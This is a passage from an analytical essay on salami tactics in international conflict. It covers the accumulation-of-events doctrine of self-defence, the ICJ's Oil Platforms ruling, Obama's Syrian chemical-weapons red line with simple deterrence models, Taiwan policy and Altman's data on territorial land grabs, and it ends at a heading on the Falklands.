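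Iran sued the United States at the ICJ in 1992 under their 1955 treaty of friendship. The treaty protected commerce between them but allowed measures necessary for a party's essential security, and the judges interpreted this exception in light of the law on self-defence. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), they found by 14 votes to two that the exception did not justify the American attacks. Iran won no money, as Dawn reported. The attacks had not interrupted any oil trade between the two countries, because the first complex was out of production and an American embargo had stopped the trade before the second attack.

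The first problem with the American case was a lack of proof. The ICJ held that the United States had to show who fired the missile at the *Sea Isle City*. The United States had recovered no missile fragments, and its satellite pictures were unclear. A Kuwaiti officer testified ten years later that he had seen the missile pass overhead, but the Arabic version of his statement left out the bearing given in the English version.

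In paragraph 64 the judges then assumed, for the sake of argument, that Iran was behind every incident, and asked whether the whole series was an armed attack on the United States. They discounted nearly all of the incidents. A missile fired from more than 100 kilometers away could not have been aimed at one particular ship. The *Texaco Caribbean* did not fly the American flag, there was no persuasive evidence about the helicopters, and no one had shown that Iran laid its mines specifically to harm American vessels. "Even taken cumulatively", the judges concluded, these incidents were not among the most grave forms of force. Because so few incidents were left to count together, the ruling gives hardly any guidance on how many well-proved attacks would add up to an armed attack.

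The list also excluded attacks on other neutral countries' ships, because the United States had not claimed to be defending those countries. Under the Nicaragua ruling, it would have needed a request from them to do so. That left only a handful of the perhaps 180 or more Iranian attacks on shipping.

When the judges considered the April attacks, they found no new attack on an American-flagged vessel except the mining of the *Samuel B. Roberts*, so they asked whether that incident was enough by itself. They did not rule out that mining a single warship could justify self-defence, but they found the evidence against Iran "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". They did not add the incidents of 1987 to this one. This seems to mean that a state that has already responded to a series of attacks with force cannot count those attacks again to justify using force later.

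### Which incidents belong to the series

Writers who support the doctrine generally say the incidents should have the same attacker and a common purpose, and be close enough in time to form one campaign. Christopher Greenwood, later a judge of the ICJ, wrote in 1987 that the attacks should come from the same state and form a reasonably coherent pattern. Yehuda Blum, a legal scholar who became Israel's ambassador to the UN, distinguished an isolated terrorist act from "one link in a long chain of such acts". These conditions are sensible, but each is hard to apply to a challenger that is trying to evade it.

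The requirement of a single author is hardest to apply to proxies. Blum would have counted attacks that a neighboring state merely knew about and tolerated. Current law is much stricter. Tsagourias (2025) explains in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors* that the usual approach attributes an armed group's attack to a state only if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or "effective control", or if the state later adopted the attack as its own. A second route, from the General Assembly's definition of aggression, depends on whether the state sent the group or was substantially involved. Tsagourias thinks the attribution rules leave most victims legally unable to act. He would allow self-defence against an armed attack regardless of who carried it out. That would help a victim facing a single persistent group, but it would not show that five separate groups were working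 for the same government.

Writers on the doctrine disagree about whether purpose should matter. Lobo suggests that an aggressive intention joins the separate acts, but Norman Feder, writing earlier, doubted that state of mind belongs in the law of self-defence at all. *Oil Platforms* shows how demanding a test of intention can be. A state that lays mines in a busy shipping lane may not care whose ship hits them, and under the judges' approach this indifference made the mines harder to count as attacks on the United States. It would be more reasonable to ask whether the minelayer knew that American ships used the lane.

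Nobody has fixed a limit on how far back a state may count attacks. Israel's count in 1969 and the American list of 1987 each covered about three months, while Cameroon's covered 31 years. A fixed period would be easy to evade, so it seems better to judge by how often the attacks came. Six months of quiet suggest that a campaign of weekly raids is over, but would be normal in a campaign of yearly ones.

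### Proportion and reprisals

Suppose ten raids over a year each kill two border guards, and the defender responds by destroying the raiders' camp and killing 15 of them. The response looks excessive compared with the last raid alone, but modest compared with all ten, which killed 20 guards. Blum argued that hardly any useful response would be proportionate if each raid had to be weighed alone. Roberto Ago, in a 1980 report to the International Law Commission, accepted that a victim of successive armed attacks could respond with a single, much larger action to end them. But he was discussing incidents that each qualified as an armed attack, so his view does not settle whether smaller incidents can be added together.

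By the 1990s, according to Tibori Szabó, supporters of the doctrine judged whether a response was proportionate by comparing it with the future attacks it was meant to prevent as well as the past ones. This makes sense, since self-defence should stop attacks rather than punish them. But the defender estimates the future attacks itself and can overestimate them. In June 1982, Palestinian gunmen in London tried to kill Israel's ambassador. The Palestine Liberation Organization denied responsibility, but three days later Israel invaded Lebanon to drive the organization from a zone 25 miles deep. At least one scholar defended the invasion as a way of preventing further attacks in the same pattern. If a whole invasion can be proportionate on this reasoning, the proportionality requirement does not limit the use of force very much.

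The ICJ was stricter in *Oil Platforms*. It found Operation Praying Mantis disproportionate to the mining of one ship, in which the ship did not sink and nobody died. It might have accepted the smaller attack of October 1987 as proportionate if that attack had been a necessary response to an armed attack by Iran. The judges doubted that it was necessary, partly because the United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines but never about military activity on the platforms.

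Armed reprisals, which use force to punish or deter after an attack has ended, are unlawful, and in principle the doctrine does not permit them. Oscar Schachter, an American international lawyer, argued in 1985 that force against the source of repeated attacks is not a reprisal if the victim has good reason to expect more and acts mainly to protect itself. This suggests asking whether the defender would still have a legal case if it had good reason to think the attacks were over. If not, its case rests on the expectation of further attacks, as it should. A defender that would have used force anyway is carrying out a reprisal.

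Self-defense and reprisal are hard to separate in practice. Walters told the Security Council that the United States hoped its bombing would discourage future Libyan terrorism, but reprisals are also meant to discourage future attacks. The British lawyer Derek Bowett had noticed in 1972 that the Council blurred the distinction too. Because it looked at each incident in isolation, it had to condemn some defensive actions as reprisals, while its silence about small and proportionate reprisals in effect tolerated them.

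Christian Tams, another international lawyer, opposes the doctrine because it could give states a more open-ended license to use force. Lobo replies that states can abuse any right of self-defence. They can, but a claim based on a series of incidents is easier to abuse than one based on a single invasion, because the claimant chooses when the series begins and which incidents belong to it. Both sides in a border dispute can do this. Nigeria and Cameroon each brought the ICJ a list of the other's incursions, and if both lists had been long enough, each government could have claimed that it was the one under attack.

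### Proposals for NATO

Hybrid attacks on NATO countries have revived interest in the doctrine. Bou Nader (2017), in *The Baltic states should adopt the self-defence pinpricks doctrine*, proposed that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania announce it as their policy. They would count unarmed acts as well as armed ones, so a small cyberattack, hostile propaganda, economic pressure and support for militias could together amount to an armed attack.

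Bou Nader describes the aim as entrapment. If the Baltic states were ready to fight early, their allies would have to choose between joining a war with Russia and destroying NATO's credibility by standing aside. These outcomes would be so bad, he argues, that the allies would station more forces in the region and Russia would leave it alone. He compares the policy to nuclear deterrence because it would succeed only if nobody had to act on it.

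The legal part of this proposal is weak. The ICJ found that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach even the customary rule against intervention, and adding such measures together does not turn them into force. The strategy also depends on a very small country threatening to start a war with Russia over propaganda and sabotage. Moscow might not believe the threat, and allies might resent it. Bou Nader opposes NATO as a whole adopting the doctrine because he fears that Turkey would use it to justify attacks on Kurdish groups and others. But the Baltic states could hardly claim a right under general international law and deny it to Turkey.

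A newer proposal stays closer to the original doctrine but extends it to several victims and several attackers. In the Lieber Institute's *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (2026), Paul Ducheine, a brigadier general at NATO's Defense College, imagines that three incidents occur on 7 December 2031 and that NATO's council declares two days later that Article 5 covers them.

| Incident | Harm | Evidence about the authors |
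|---|---|---|
| Malicious phone update | Disables payment services used by 37% of Europeans; riots and looting follow | It came from Belarusian internet addresses |
| Ransomware on a European rail network | Strands passengers; a collision kills several people | Chechen hackers with strong ties to Russian foreign intelligence designed it |
| Sabotage of a Scandinavian power link | Stockholm loses power and heating in winter; Jutland loses power too | Police arrest three people with Russian and Belarusian diplomatic credentials |

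If a bomb had caused the railway collision, few would hesitate to call it a use of force, but several deaths would probably not make it an armed attack. The evidence against Russia is also incomplete. The hackers designed the ransomware, but somebody else may have used it, and even strong ties to an intelligence service do not amount to effective control. On a strict view, the incident may not be attributable to Russia at all.

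The other two incidents add less than they seem to. The phone update did great economic damage, but the rioters themselves chose to loot shops, and an attacker can route an operation through another country's computers. The evidence is strongest for the power cut, but it points to two governments. No state has a strong claim that another state has committed an armed attack against it once the three incidents are sorted by attacker and victim.

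Ducheine's version would remove this sorting. It would combine the effects, treat the allies as one victim, and treat the attackers as one attacker if they were sufficiently related, for example through a coordinated campaign under some kind of unified command. He argues that NATO already treats its members as one victim, because an attack on one is an attack on all. This does not quite follow, because Article 5 extends the consequences of an armed attack on one member to the others, but does not obviously turn lesser injuries to several members into an armed attack.

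There is still a good reason to want such a rule. A challenger that harms ten allies slightly is using salami tactics across countries instead of over time, and it benefits if the law assesses the harm to each ally separately. But the rule would be new, as the Lieber Institute post acknowledges, and it would require evidence of a common command. The post accepts that such evidence often takes significant time to gather, which would make it difficult to reach a decision in two days.

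### How a calculating challenger would respond

Suppose the challenger from the earlier example wants ten slices worth 3 each, and a loss of 12 is grave enough to count as an armed attack. If each slice counts separately under the law, the challenger can take all ten without giving the defender a right to use force. If the slices count together with no time limit, the fourth reaches the threshold. A challenger that wants to stay below it must stop at three slices, worth 9, and gains nothing by slicing because it could have taken the 9 at once.

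The attacker gains by going slowly. If only attacks from the last two years count, it can take one slice about every eight months and have all ten in a little over six years. It also gains by using proxies. If the law treats four groups as separate attackers, they could divide the ten slices so that none takes more than three.

Doubt about who was responsible helps the challenger even more. Suppose the defender can count only the slices it can prove the challenger carried out, and that each proof succeeds or fails independently. If the chance of proving each slice is one in two, there is a 17 percent chance that the defender will have proved fewer than four by the time the challenger has taken all ten. If the chance is one in four, this rises to 78 percent. A defender that wants to rely on the doctrine therefore has to investigate minor incidents thoroughly when they happen, including those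 it does not intend to answer with force.

An aggregate rule also creates a risk for the defender. If a challenger has taken three slices and the fourth will cross the threshold, it has little reason to stop there when seizing all seven remaining slices at once would bring the same response. Proportionality reduces this risk because it allows a defender to use more force against the larger seizure. The response therefore has to depend on what the challenger has taken and is still likely to take, even after the series as a whole has become an armed attack.

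## Syria's chemical weapons: whether a red line should be clear or ambiguous

A government that draws its own red line instead of relying on the law of armed attack can choose where to put it and how loosely to word it. The best-known recent example is President Barack Obama's 2012 warning to Syria about chemical weapons. Syria's government crossed the line, gave up its declared arsenal to avoid punishment, and then kept gassing its opponents with a different chemical.

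### The warning and the Ghouta attack

Syria's uprising against President Bashar al-Assad began in March 2011, and by the following summer it had become a civil war. At a news conference on 20 August 2012, a reporter asked President Obama about using American force. Obama had no plans to use it then, but he said the United States would consider a red line crossed if it were to "start seeing a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". That, he added, "would change my calculus".

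ABC News' *President Obama's 'Red Line'* (2013) points out that Obama's red line was less clear than the usual summary, that Assad must not use chemical weapons on his own people. Obama also included moving the weapons, did not specify an amount and left the consequences open. PolitiFact (2013) saw no confusion, because Obama was answering a question about military force and the red line was the point at which he might use it. Both readings are fair, since Assad could tell that chemical weapons were riskier for him than other weapons, but not how many he could use or what would happen if he used more.

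*Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, gives the most detailed record of what followed. It reviews 498 reports of chemical attacks and accepts 336, each backed by at least one highly reliable source or two independent ones. It attributes about 98 percent of these to the government and the rest to the Islamic State group. The earliest was in Homs on 23 December 2012, four months after Obama's warning, and about thirty more followed in the next eight months. In June 2013 the White House concluded that Syria had used sarin, a nerve agent, on a small scale, and promised the rebels military support but did not strike.

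On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Eastern Ghouta and Moadamiya, two opposition areas outside Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. Obama decided to bomb Syria but first asked Congress for approval, which was far from certain. On 4 September he said that the world, not he, had set the red line by outlawing chemical weapons. The next week he postponed the strikes. Within days his secretary of state, John Kerry, and Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, agreed on a plan to remove and destroy Syria's chemical weapons. The UN Security Council unanimously backed disarmament on 27 September. In October Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

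Obama would have had trouble justifying the strikes under international law. Syria had attacked its own population, not another state, so nobody could claim self-defence against an armed attack under Article 51, and Russia could veto any Security Council authorization. The red line was therefore purely political. Obama had drawn it, and he also had to judge whether Syria had crossed it and decide how to respond.

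### From sarin to chlorine

The agreement changed what the United States was asking for. *Crossing the Red Line* (Robinson, Diehl and Pack, 2014) distinguishes deterrent red lines, which tell a rival not to do something and stand indefinitely, from compellent ones, which demand that it do something, usually by a deadline. Syria now had to disarm by the middle of 2014. By August of that year, an international operation had destroyed all the chemical weapons materials Syria had declared. In January 2016 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, confirmed that Syria had disarmed.

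By then the government had been dropping chlorine for almost two years. Chlorine has many peaceful uses, such as purifying water, and WJCT's *More Than 300 Chemical Attacks Launched During Syrian Civil War, Study Says* notes that it was not part of the disarmament deal. By substituting chlorine, the government used a chemical outside the inspectors' inventory, but its attacks were still unlawful. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon, and the State Department said in 2014 that chlorine attacks would violate it.

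According to Schneider and Lütkefend, chlorine suited the government because it was cheap, easy to buy and simple to store. It was also far less lethal than sarin, so an attack was less likely to make international headlines. Many of its symptoms resemble those of other injuries, which made attacks harder to identify. It was still frightening, because it is heavier than air and sinks into the basements where people shelter from ordinary bombs.

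The weapon was crude. Early versions put an industrial gas vessel inside a metal drum, copying the "barrel bombs" of explosives and shrapnel that helicopters were already dropping. Later ones were a single canister, usually yellow, in a steel cradle with tail fins and small wheels that let the crew roll it down a ramp. Each held enough gas, in theory, to cover a city block at a lethal concentration. Helicopters usually dropped them from at least 3,000 meters to avoid anti-aircraft missiles, and accurate aiming was almost impossible from that height.

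Winning battles was at most a secondary reason for the government to use chlorine. As rebels overran most of Idlib province between March and June 2015, it carried out 58 chlorine attacks there, of which only three hit contested areas. Most hit towns behind the front, some far behind it. Schneider and Lütkefend see this as collective punishment, meant to make life in rebel areas unbearable so that civilians would leave or turn against the rebels.

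The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in April 2014. More than 40 states found its investigation of chlorine attacks on three northern towns conclusive enough to blame a specific Syrian general and his associates. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW body to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Russia vetoed the renewal of that body's mandate in November 2017.

The United States responded with force only twice. After a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhoun on 4 April 2017, the United States, now under President Donald Trump, fired missiles at a government airbase. On 7 April 2018 two chlorine canisters fell on Douma, the last rebel-held town near Damascus, and killed at least 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France struck government sites.

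The Douma attack was unusual only in its results. Investigators had found canisters of almost the same design at dozens of earlier sites, but at Douma the gas sank into a basement where several families were sheltering, and pictures of the dead were seen around the world. Judging by what the United States punished, the red line in force by 2018 depended less on which chemical Syria used than on how many people it visibly killed at once.

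### What the line deterred

The count of attacks does not settle whether Obama's warning worked, though many readers will take it as proof of failure. Schneider and Lütkefend find that about 90 percent of the confirmed attacks came after the "red line" incident, which they date to Ghouta in August 2013. Counting from the warning itself raises the figure to 100 percent, which looks even worse, but the dataset has no confirmed attack before the warning and so offers no earlier period to compare.

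Comparing monthly rates is more useful. If 90 percent of the attacks came after Ghouta, there were about 34 in the eight months from the first attack to Ghouta, or around four a month, and about 300 in the following 55 months, or between five and six a month. The increase is modest, and some of it may not be real, because medical workers had little experience of chemical attacks in the first years of the war and reporting was patchy before Ghouta. The disarmament deal clearly did not make chemical attacks rarer, but the figures are weak evidence that Obama's decision not to strike made them much more frequent.

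The main change was that the attacks became less deadly. Medical workers and first responders counted 188 deaths directly from chlorine and more than 5,000 injuries. That is less than one death per attack across about 300 recorded chlorine attacks, and the Ghouta attack alone killed more people than all of them together. The threat of force in 2013 and the disarmament that followed probably prevented some further massacres with nerve agents, but not all of them. The attack on Khan Shaykhoun shows that Syria had kept some sarin or made more.

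The red line did not restrict conventional weapons. Barrel bombs first appeared in Aleppo province in August 2012, the month of Obama's warning. The Violations Documentation Center, a Syrian monitoring group, found that indiscriminate violence such as bombing, gassing and sieges accounted for 48 percent of civilian casualties in 2012 and 88 percent in 2017. The warning did not cause this shift, because the air force had already begun bombing cities in March 2012. But the Syrian government could empty a town with explosives, so it gave up little by using less sarin. Its restraint is therefore weaker evidence that deterrence worked than it would be if sarin had been essential to its strategy.

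The effect of the 2018 strikes is also hard to judge. By January 2019, Schneider and Lütkefend had confirmed no attacks after Douma. But the government had by then recaptured the Damascus suburbs, and chemical attacks had always clustered around major battles. Robinson, Diehl and Pack warn that the absence of a forbidden act does not prove that the threat prevented it. By May 2020, GPPi had accepted 349 of 519 reported attacks in its updated dataset, but the increase from its earlier count may include older attacks confirmed late as well as new ones.

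Schneider and Lütkefend recommend punishing the units responsible, above all the helicopter fleet. Outside experts estimated that only 10 to 15 of the air force's 51 transport helicopters of the relevant type still worked in July 2018. The same aircraft dropped chlorine and ordinary barrel bombs, so losing them would have hurt the government much more than chlorine helped it, and would have made it harder to replace chlorine with explosives.

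### Four weaknesses in red lines

In his thesis, Altman identifies four weaknesses that challengers exploit in a rival's red line. The line may be arbitrary, with no natural boundary to support it; imprecise, so that nobody knows exactly which acts it forbids; incomplete, leaving out another way to the same end; or unverifiable, so that the defender cannot be sure of a breach. Syria's government had the chance to exploit all four.

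| Weakness | What a challenger can do | Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Go slightly past the line and argue that little has changed | "A whole bunch" of weapons has no natural boundary, unlike none at all |
| Imprecise | Act where the wording leaves room for doubt | Small attacks in the months before Ghouta |
| Incomplete | Reach the same end by a means that the line leaves out | Chlorine after the deal, and barrel bombs throughout |
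| Unverifiable | Hide the act or dispute the evidence | Undeclared sarin, and the end of the joint investigation |

Better wording can make a red line more precise, but the line may still be incomplete or hard to verify. A ban on sarin alone would be precise but would leave out chlorine. A ban on all chemical weapons would be more complete but harder to verify, because water-treatment plants also use chlorine. Altman (2018) therefore warns in the slides *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* that a clear declared policy is "no panacea".

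Vague wording can also suit both sides. Israel has long promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In 1968 its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, told American officials that an untested and unannounced weapon would not count. Under that reading, Israel could build a bomb without breaking its promise, and the United States could avoid confronting a friend.

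Leaving small breaches unpunished can weaken even a well-drawn line. Jackson quotes Schelling's remark that salami tactics make a commitment "appear porous and infirm" without quite triggering it. Jackson's example is North Korea, which he thinks keeps its small acts of violence against South Korea below the level at which the allies would retaliate. Unanswered chlorine attacks in Syria probably had a similar effect, because each one was further evidence that the American line did not cover chlorine, despite what the State Department said about the treaty.

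### The case for clarity and the case for doubt

Schelling thought that rivals can best observe limits that both recognize without negotiating the details. One of his examples was poison gas. Two enemies can settle on "no gas" without discussion, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. A river or an international border works in the same way, because each side knows where the other will think the line is. By this standard, Obama would have done better to forbid any use of chemical weapons, a limit that the treaty had already made familiar.

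A clear red line shows the challenger how far it can safely go, and the challenger may treat everything short of the line as permitted. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that leaders usually avoid unambiguous commitments because they want to keep their options open. Such vagueness suits the leader, but it may not help to deter anyone.

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, shows formally that doubt can deter in a related setting. It models a small power that may have acquired weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections. A stronger rival that cannot tell whether the small power is armed may hesitate to attack. The small power therefore gets some of the protection of the weapons without having them, which reduces its incentive to acquire them. This result does not show that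 vague red lines work, because a vague red line creates doubt about how a state will respond rather than about what weapons it has.

A government can also be clear about the forbidden act and vague about the punishment, whereas Obama's 2012 warning was vague about both. In September 1962 President John Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. He was fairly plain about the forbidden act but did not say how the United States would respond. NATO's Article 5 similarly leaves the response to each ally. This combination keeps the defender's options open without leaving the challenger room to argue about what is forbidden. It does not always deter, and Kennedy's warning came after the Soviet Union had decided to send the missiles.

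### A line at 10, or somewhere between 5 and 15

A simple model shows what a defender can gain from an uncertain line. Suppose a challenger chooses how much to take, *x*. It keeps *x* if it stays short of the line. If it crosses, war follows, and it keeps nothing and loses *W*. Assume for now that the challenger fully believes the threat.

If both sides know that the line is at 10, the challenger takes just under 10 and there is no war. Now suppose the challenger knows only that the line is somewhere from 5 to 15, with every point equally likely. The average is still 10. For a take between 5 and 15, the chance of war is (*x* − 5)/10, so the challenger's expected gain is:

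*x*(15 − *x*)/10 − *W*(*x* − 5)/10

This is highest at *x* = (15 − *W*)/2, although the challenger never takes less than 5, because 5 is safe. If *W* is 3, it takes 6 and runs a 10 percent risk of war. Its expected gain is 5.1, barely more than the 5 it could take without risk. If *W* is 5 or more, it takes only 5. Even if *W* is 0, so that losing what it tried to take is the only harm from war, it takes only 7.5.

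The defender usually does better with the uncertain line too. It loses 10 with the clear line. With the uncertain line and *W* at 3, it loses 6 nine times in ten and fights a war one time in ten, so it does better on average unless it would lose more than 46 in a war. It could lose more than that if the war were nuclear.

A clear line at 5 would be better still, since the defender would lose less than 5 and never have to fight. But the challenger may not believe that anyone would go to war over 5. Ambiguity is most useful to a defender that cannot credibly promise to fight early but might do so. It also requires the challenger to be truly unsure when the defender will fight. If the challenger knows that the defender will fight only at 10, vague language will not stop it from taking 9.

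Probing reduces ambiguity. If the challenger takes 6 and nothing happens, it can take 6 again repeatedly without risk, provided the line is fixed and each later take counts separately. A challenger that expects many rounds also has reason to test the line harder at the start, because it can repeat whatever proves safe. If it expects ten rounds and a war would end the series, its best take is about 7.4, with a 24 percent risk of war in the first round and none afterward. The small attacks before Ghouta may have served the Syrian government in this way, though there is no direct evidence that it planned them as tests.

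The line may not stay fixed, however, as Gould-Davies warned in Almendron's *What are Putin's red lines?*, citing Obama's 2012 promise of "enormous consequences". In Syria the line moved in both directions, since Obama did not strike after Ghouta and Trump did after Khan Shaykhoun. If the line moved at random before every round, a successful probe in one round would not show where the line will be in the next. But a challenger that still took 6 each time would have a 65 percent chance of causing at least one war in ten rounds. A defender that wants to keep its rival guessing indefinitely must therefore risk war repeatedly.

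The model also assumes that the challenger controls exactly how much it takes, but the Syrian government could not control how many people a chlorine attack killed. The same kind of canister might kill nobody in one village and might kill 43 people in Douma. When results vary this much, a cautious challenger has to stay well short of even a clear line, which removes part of the advantage of ambiguity.

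### When the challenger doubts the threat

So far the challenger has been sure that crossing the line means war. Now let *q* be the chance that the defender will enforce its line at all, and suppose there is nothing to take beyond 15. With *W* at 3 and the line somewhere from 5 to 15, the challenger's best take becomes 5/*q* + 1, capped at 15. With a clear line at 10, the challenger either stops just short of it or ignores it and takes all 15. The table assumes that the challenger estimates *q* correctly.

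| Chance of enforcement | Clear line: take | Clear line: risk of war | Uncertain line: take | Uncertain line: risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | just under 10 | 0% | 6 | 10% |
| 80% | just under 10 | 0% | 7.25 | 18% |
| 50% | just under 10 | 0% | 11 | 30% |
| 25% | 15 | 25% | 15 | 25% |

The challenger respects the clear line until the chance of enforcement falls below about 28 percent, because it can safely take almost 10 and has little reason to gamble for more. With the uncertain line, the challenger takes more than 10 once the chance falls below 56 percent, and it also runs a considerable risk of war. Ambiguity therefore helps a defender whose threats are highly credible and harms one whose threats are in doubt. If vague wording makes the challenger suspect a bluff, the defender may lose more from ambiguity than it gains.

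A clear public threat may be more believable because a leader who backs down from it will look weak. But it also does more harm if the leader has misjudged the adversary. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, point out that an adversary can ignore a declared line, leaving the United States to carry out its threat or back down. They still think giving up red lines altogether would be a mistake.

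Whether an enemy believes a threat also depends on who decides whether to carry it out. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff*, Schelling discusses proposals to give military commanders authority over nuclear weapons in peacetime. He thought part of the motive was "to substitute military boldness for civilian hesitancy", or at least to make the enemy think so. Sending a senior officer to a threatened place could likewise suggest that he had the power to act without waiting for Washington. In 2013 Obama instead asked Congress for approval, which gave hundreds of legislators a chance to stop the strikes. This was more democratic and probably wiser than Schelling's examples, but it made the strikes less likely, and Assad could see that.

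Even so, the threat was credible enough to produce the disarmament deal. It was most useful before Congress voted, because Syria and Russia did not know how the vote would go, and a vote against an attack might have ended the threat. Syria gave up weapons it had spent decades acquiring to avoid an attack that might never have come.

### Taiwan

The main current argument over deliberate ambiguity concerns Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims. Since recognizing the government in Beijing in 1979, the United States has generally avoided saying whether it would fight for Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act of that year describes any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force as a matter of "grave concern" but does not commit the United States to defending the island. The policy is meant to deter China from attacking, since the United States might intervene, and to deter Taiwan from declaring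 independence, since American help might not come if that provoked a war.

Richard Haass and David Sacks argued in *American Support for Taiwan Must Be Unambiguous* (2020) that ambiguity about whether the United States would defend Taiwan was no longer enough to deter an increasingly powerful China, and that the United States should say it would respond to any use of force against the island. Critics feared that such a promise would provoke Beijing or embolden Taiwan. President Joe Biden later said several times that American forces would defend the island, and each time his officials said the policy had not changed. These conflicting statements may have made China think American intervention more likely while leaving the formal ambiguity in place, but they could also have suggested that the government was undecided.

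In the model, the disagreement is partly about *q*. If China is nearly certain that the United States would respond to a serious attack, doubt about exactly where the line lies may discourage smaller steps. If China thinks the United States would probably not respond, a clear commitment is better, provided China believes it. The best argument for the present policy concerns Taiwan's own behavior, which the model leaves out. The model also fits an invasion of the main island poorly, because China would be trying to take everything at once.

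It fits Taiwan's outlying islands better. Altman notes in his slides that analysts usually plan for an invasion, a blockade or coercive bombing. He would add the sudden seizure of Itu Aba, in the South China Sea, or of Kinmen and Matsu, which lie close to the Chinese coast. The Taiwan Relations Act defines Taiwan as the main island and the Pescadores, so it covers none of these. A promise to defend "Taiwan" as the Act defines it would be clear but would leave these islands out, and might even draw attention to the omission. Congress dealt with the same problem in 1955 by authorizing the president to protect Taiwan, the Pescadores and unspecified "related positions", which left China to guess whether Kinmen and Matsu were among them.

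Altman thinks tripwires are often the best way to deter such seizures, and cites the Western garrisons in West Berlin during the Cold War. A challenger that overruns a garrison cannot easily claim a misunderstanding, whereas it can dispute what a statement meant. He regards the lack of a Japanese tripwire on the Senkakus, islands that Japan controls and China claims, as a serious vulnerability, and warns that the chance to place one is shrinking as China grows stronger. But putting troops on a disputed island can itself be a provocation and a fait accompli. An ally's soldiers may not deter an attack, and stationing American troops may not be worth the risks and costs. Sending American troops to Kinmen, within sight of the Chinese mainland, might itself start a crisis.

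## Land seized since 1918: how often small seizures succeed and when they lead to war

Kinmen, Matsu and the Senkakus resemble the places that states have typically seized over the past century. The political scientist Dan Altman has spent more than a decade recording these seizures, and his figures are the main evidence on how often a challenger can take a small piece of land without starting a war.

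### Three ways to take territory

Altman explains his categories with the example of a gunman who wants another man's wallet. The gunman can use brute force by shooting the man and taking the wallet. He can use coercion by threatening to shoot unless the man hands it over. Or he can attempt a fait accompli by grabbing the wallet and betting that the man will not attack him to get it back. Between states, brute force means trying to conquer a whole country, as Iraq did with Kuwait in 1990. Germany used coercion in 1938 to obtain the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia. A land grab is a fait accompli in which a state takes part of another's territory and hopes to keep it without a war.

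Researchers code a case as a land grab only if they judge that the challenger meant to stay; otherwise, it was a raid. Coerced cessions are easier to identify because Altman counts only those that followed a publicly declared threat. Political scientists commonly define war using the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths from the Correlates of War project, a long-running dataset. Under that rule, a seizure that kills several hundred soldiers may be counted as not having led to war.

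### The main counts

Altman's 2017 article *By fait accompli, not coercion* counts 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016, and only 13 cessions won by public threats. The comparison slightly favors land grabs, because it includes those where the challenger later lost the land, but only threats that succeeded. Governments may also have ceded land after private threats, which the count leaves out. But even if there were three times as many coerced cessions, land grabs would still be far more common.

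A state can sometimes gain land by seizing it when a threat of war would fail. Suppose two states each hold half of a territory worth 100. In a war over all of it, each would have an even chance of winning and would suffer losses of 10, so each expects 40 from fighting. If the challenger demands another 8 and threatens war, the defender has no reason to believe the threat, because the challenger would be giving up 50 for an expected 40. But if the challenger seizes the 8 overnight, the defender still has 42, which is more than it could expect from a war, so it lets the land go. According to Altman, a challenger does not need credibility to make a gain this way, though credibility helps it keep the gain.

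| What Altman counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest attempts of every size | 1918–2024 | 175 |
| Land grabs | 1918–2016 | 112 |
| Cessions won by public threat | 1918–2016 | 13 |
| Seizures of islands | 1918–2018 | 36 |
| Seizures of islands that led to war | 1918–2018 | 1 |

The first figure comes from his book *Taking Territory*, which the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) summarizes. That figure includes attempts to conquer whole states, so it is not simply an update of the 112.

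In his thesis, Altman found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted geographical gray areas, either islands lying between two countries or stretches of unclear border. These are physical versions of the weak red lines he describes elsewhere. The challenger can claim that the land was always its own, and the defender may doubt that anyone will help it over such an obscure place. Altman concludes that seizures in gray areas are less likely to provoke war and therefore happen more often.

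According to Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), challengers before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid war. The Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* cites 65 of these limited seizures after 1945. If that figure and the total of 112 come from compatible versions of the data, there were 47 land grabs in the 28 years to 1945, or about 1.7 a year, and then about 0.9 a year until 2016. So land grabs became rarer, especially given how many new states appeared. But the 2020 article finds no decline in seizures of the safest targets, small places with few people and no garrison.

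### How often a seizure leads to war

Only one of the 36 island seizures, just under 3 percent, led to war, and no third country fired a shot to defend a victim. With so few cases, that result is consistent with a true risk anywhere from well under 1 percent to about 14 percent, if the seizures were independent and equally risky. Altman also counts only 28 of the 36 as unique, so the effective sample is smaller. A seizure that avoids war can still fail, since the challenger may give the island back under diplomatic pressure.

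The island figure does not apply to land grabs in general. Altman's 2020 article treats a low population and the absence of a garrison as features that reduce the risk of war, and finds that challengers increasingly sought territory with these features. A challenger that meets a garrison has to attack or capture soldiers, which makes it harder for the defending government to do nothing. If people live in the territory, doing nothing also means abandoning them to foreign rule. Size matters too, because a larger area is usually worth more and its seizure is harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding about a border.

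Yet the Dickey Center summary also says that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945. Both findings can be true because wars between states have been so rare since then that a small share of seizures can account for many of them.

### The Falklands, 1982

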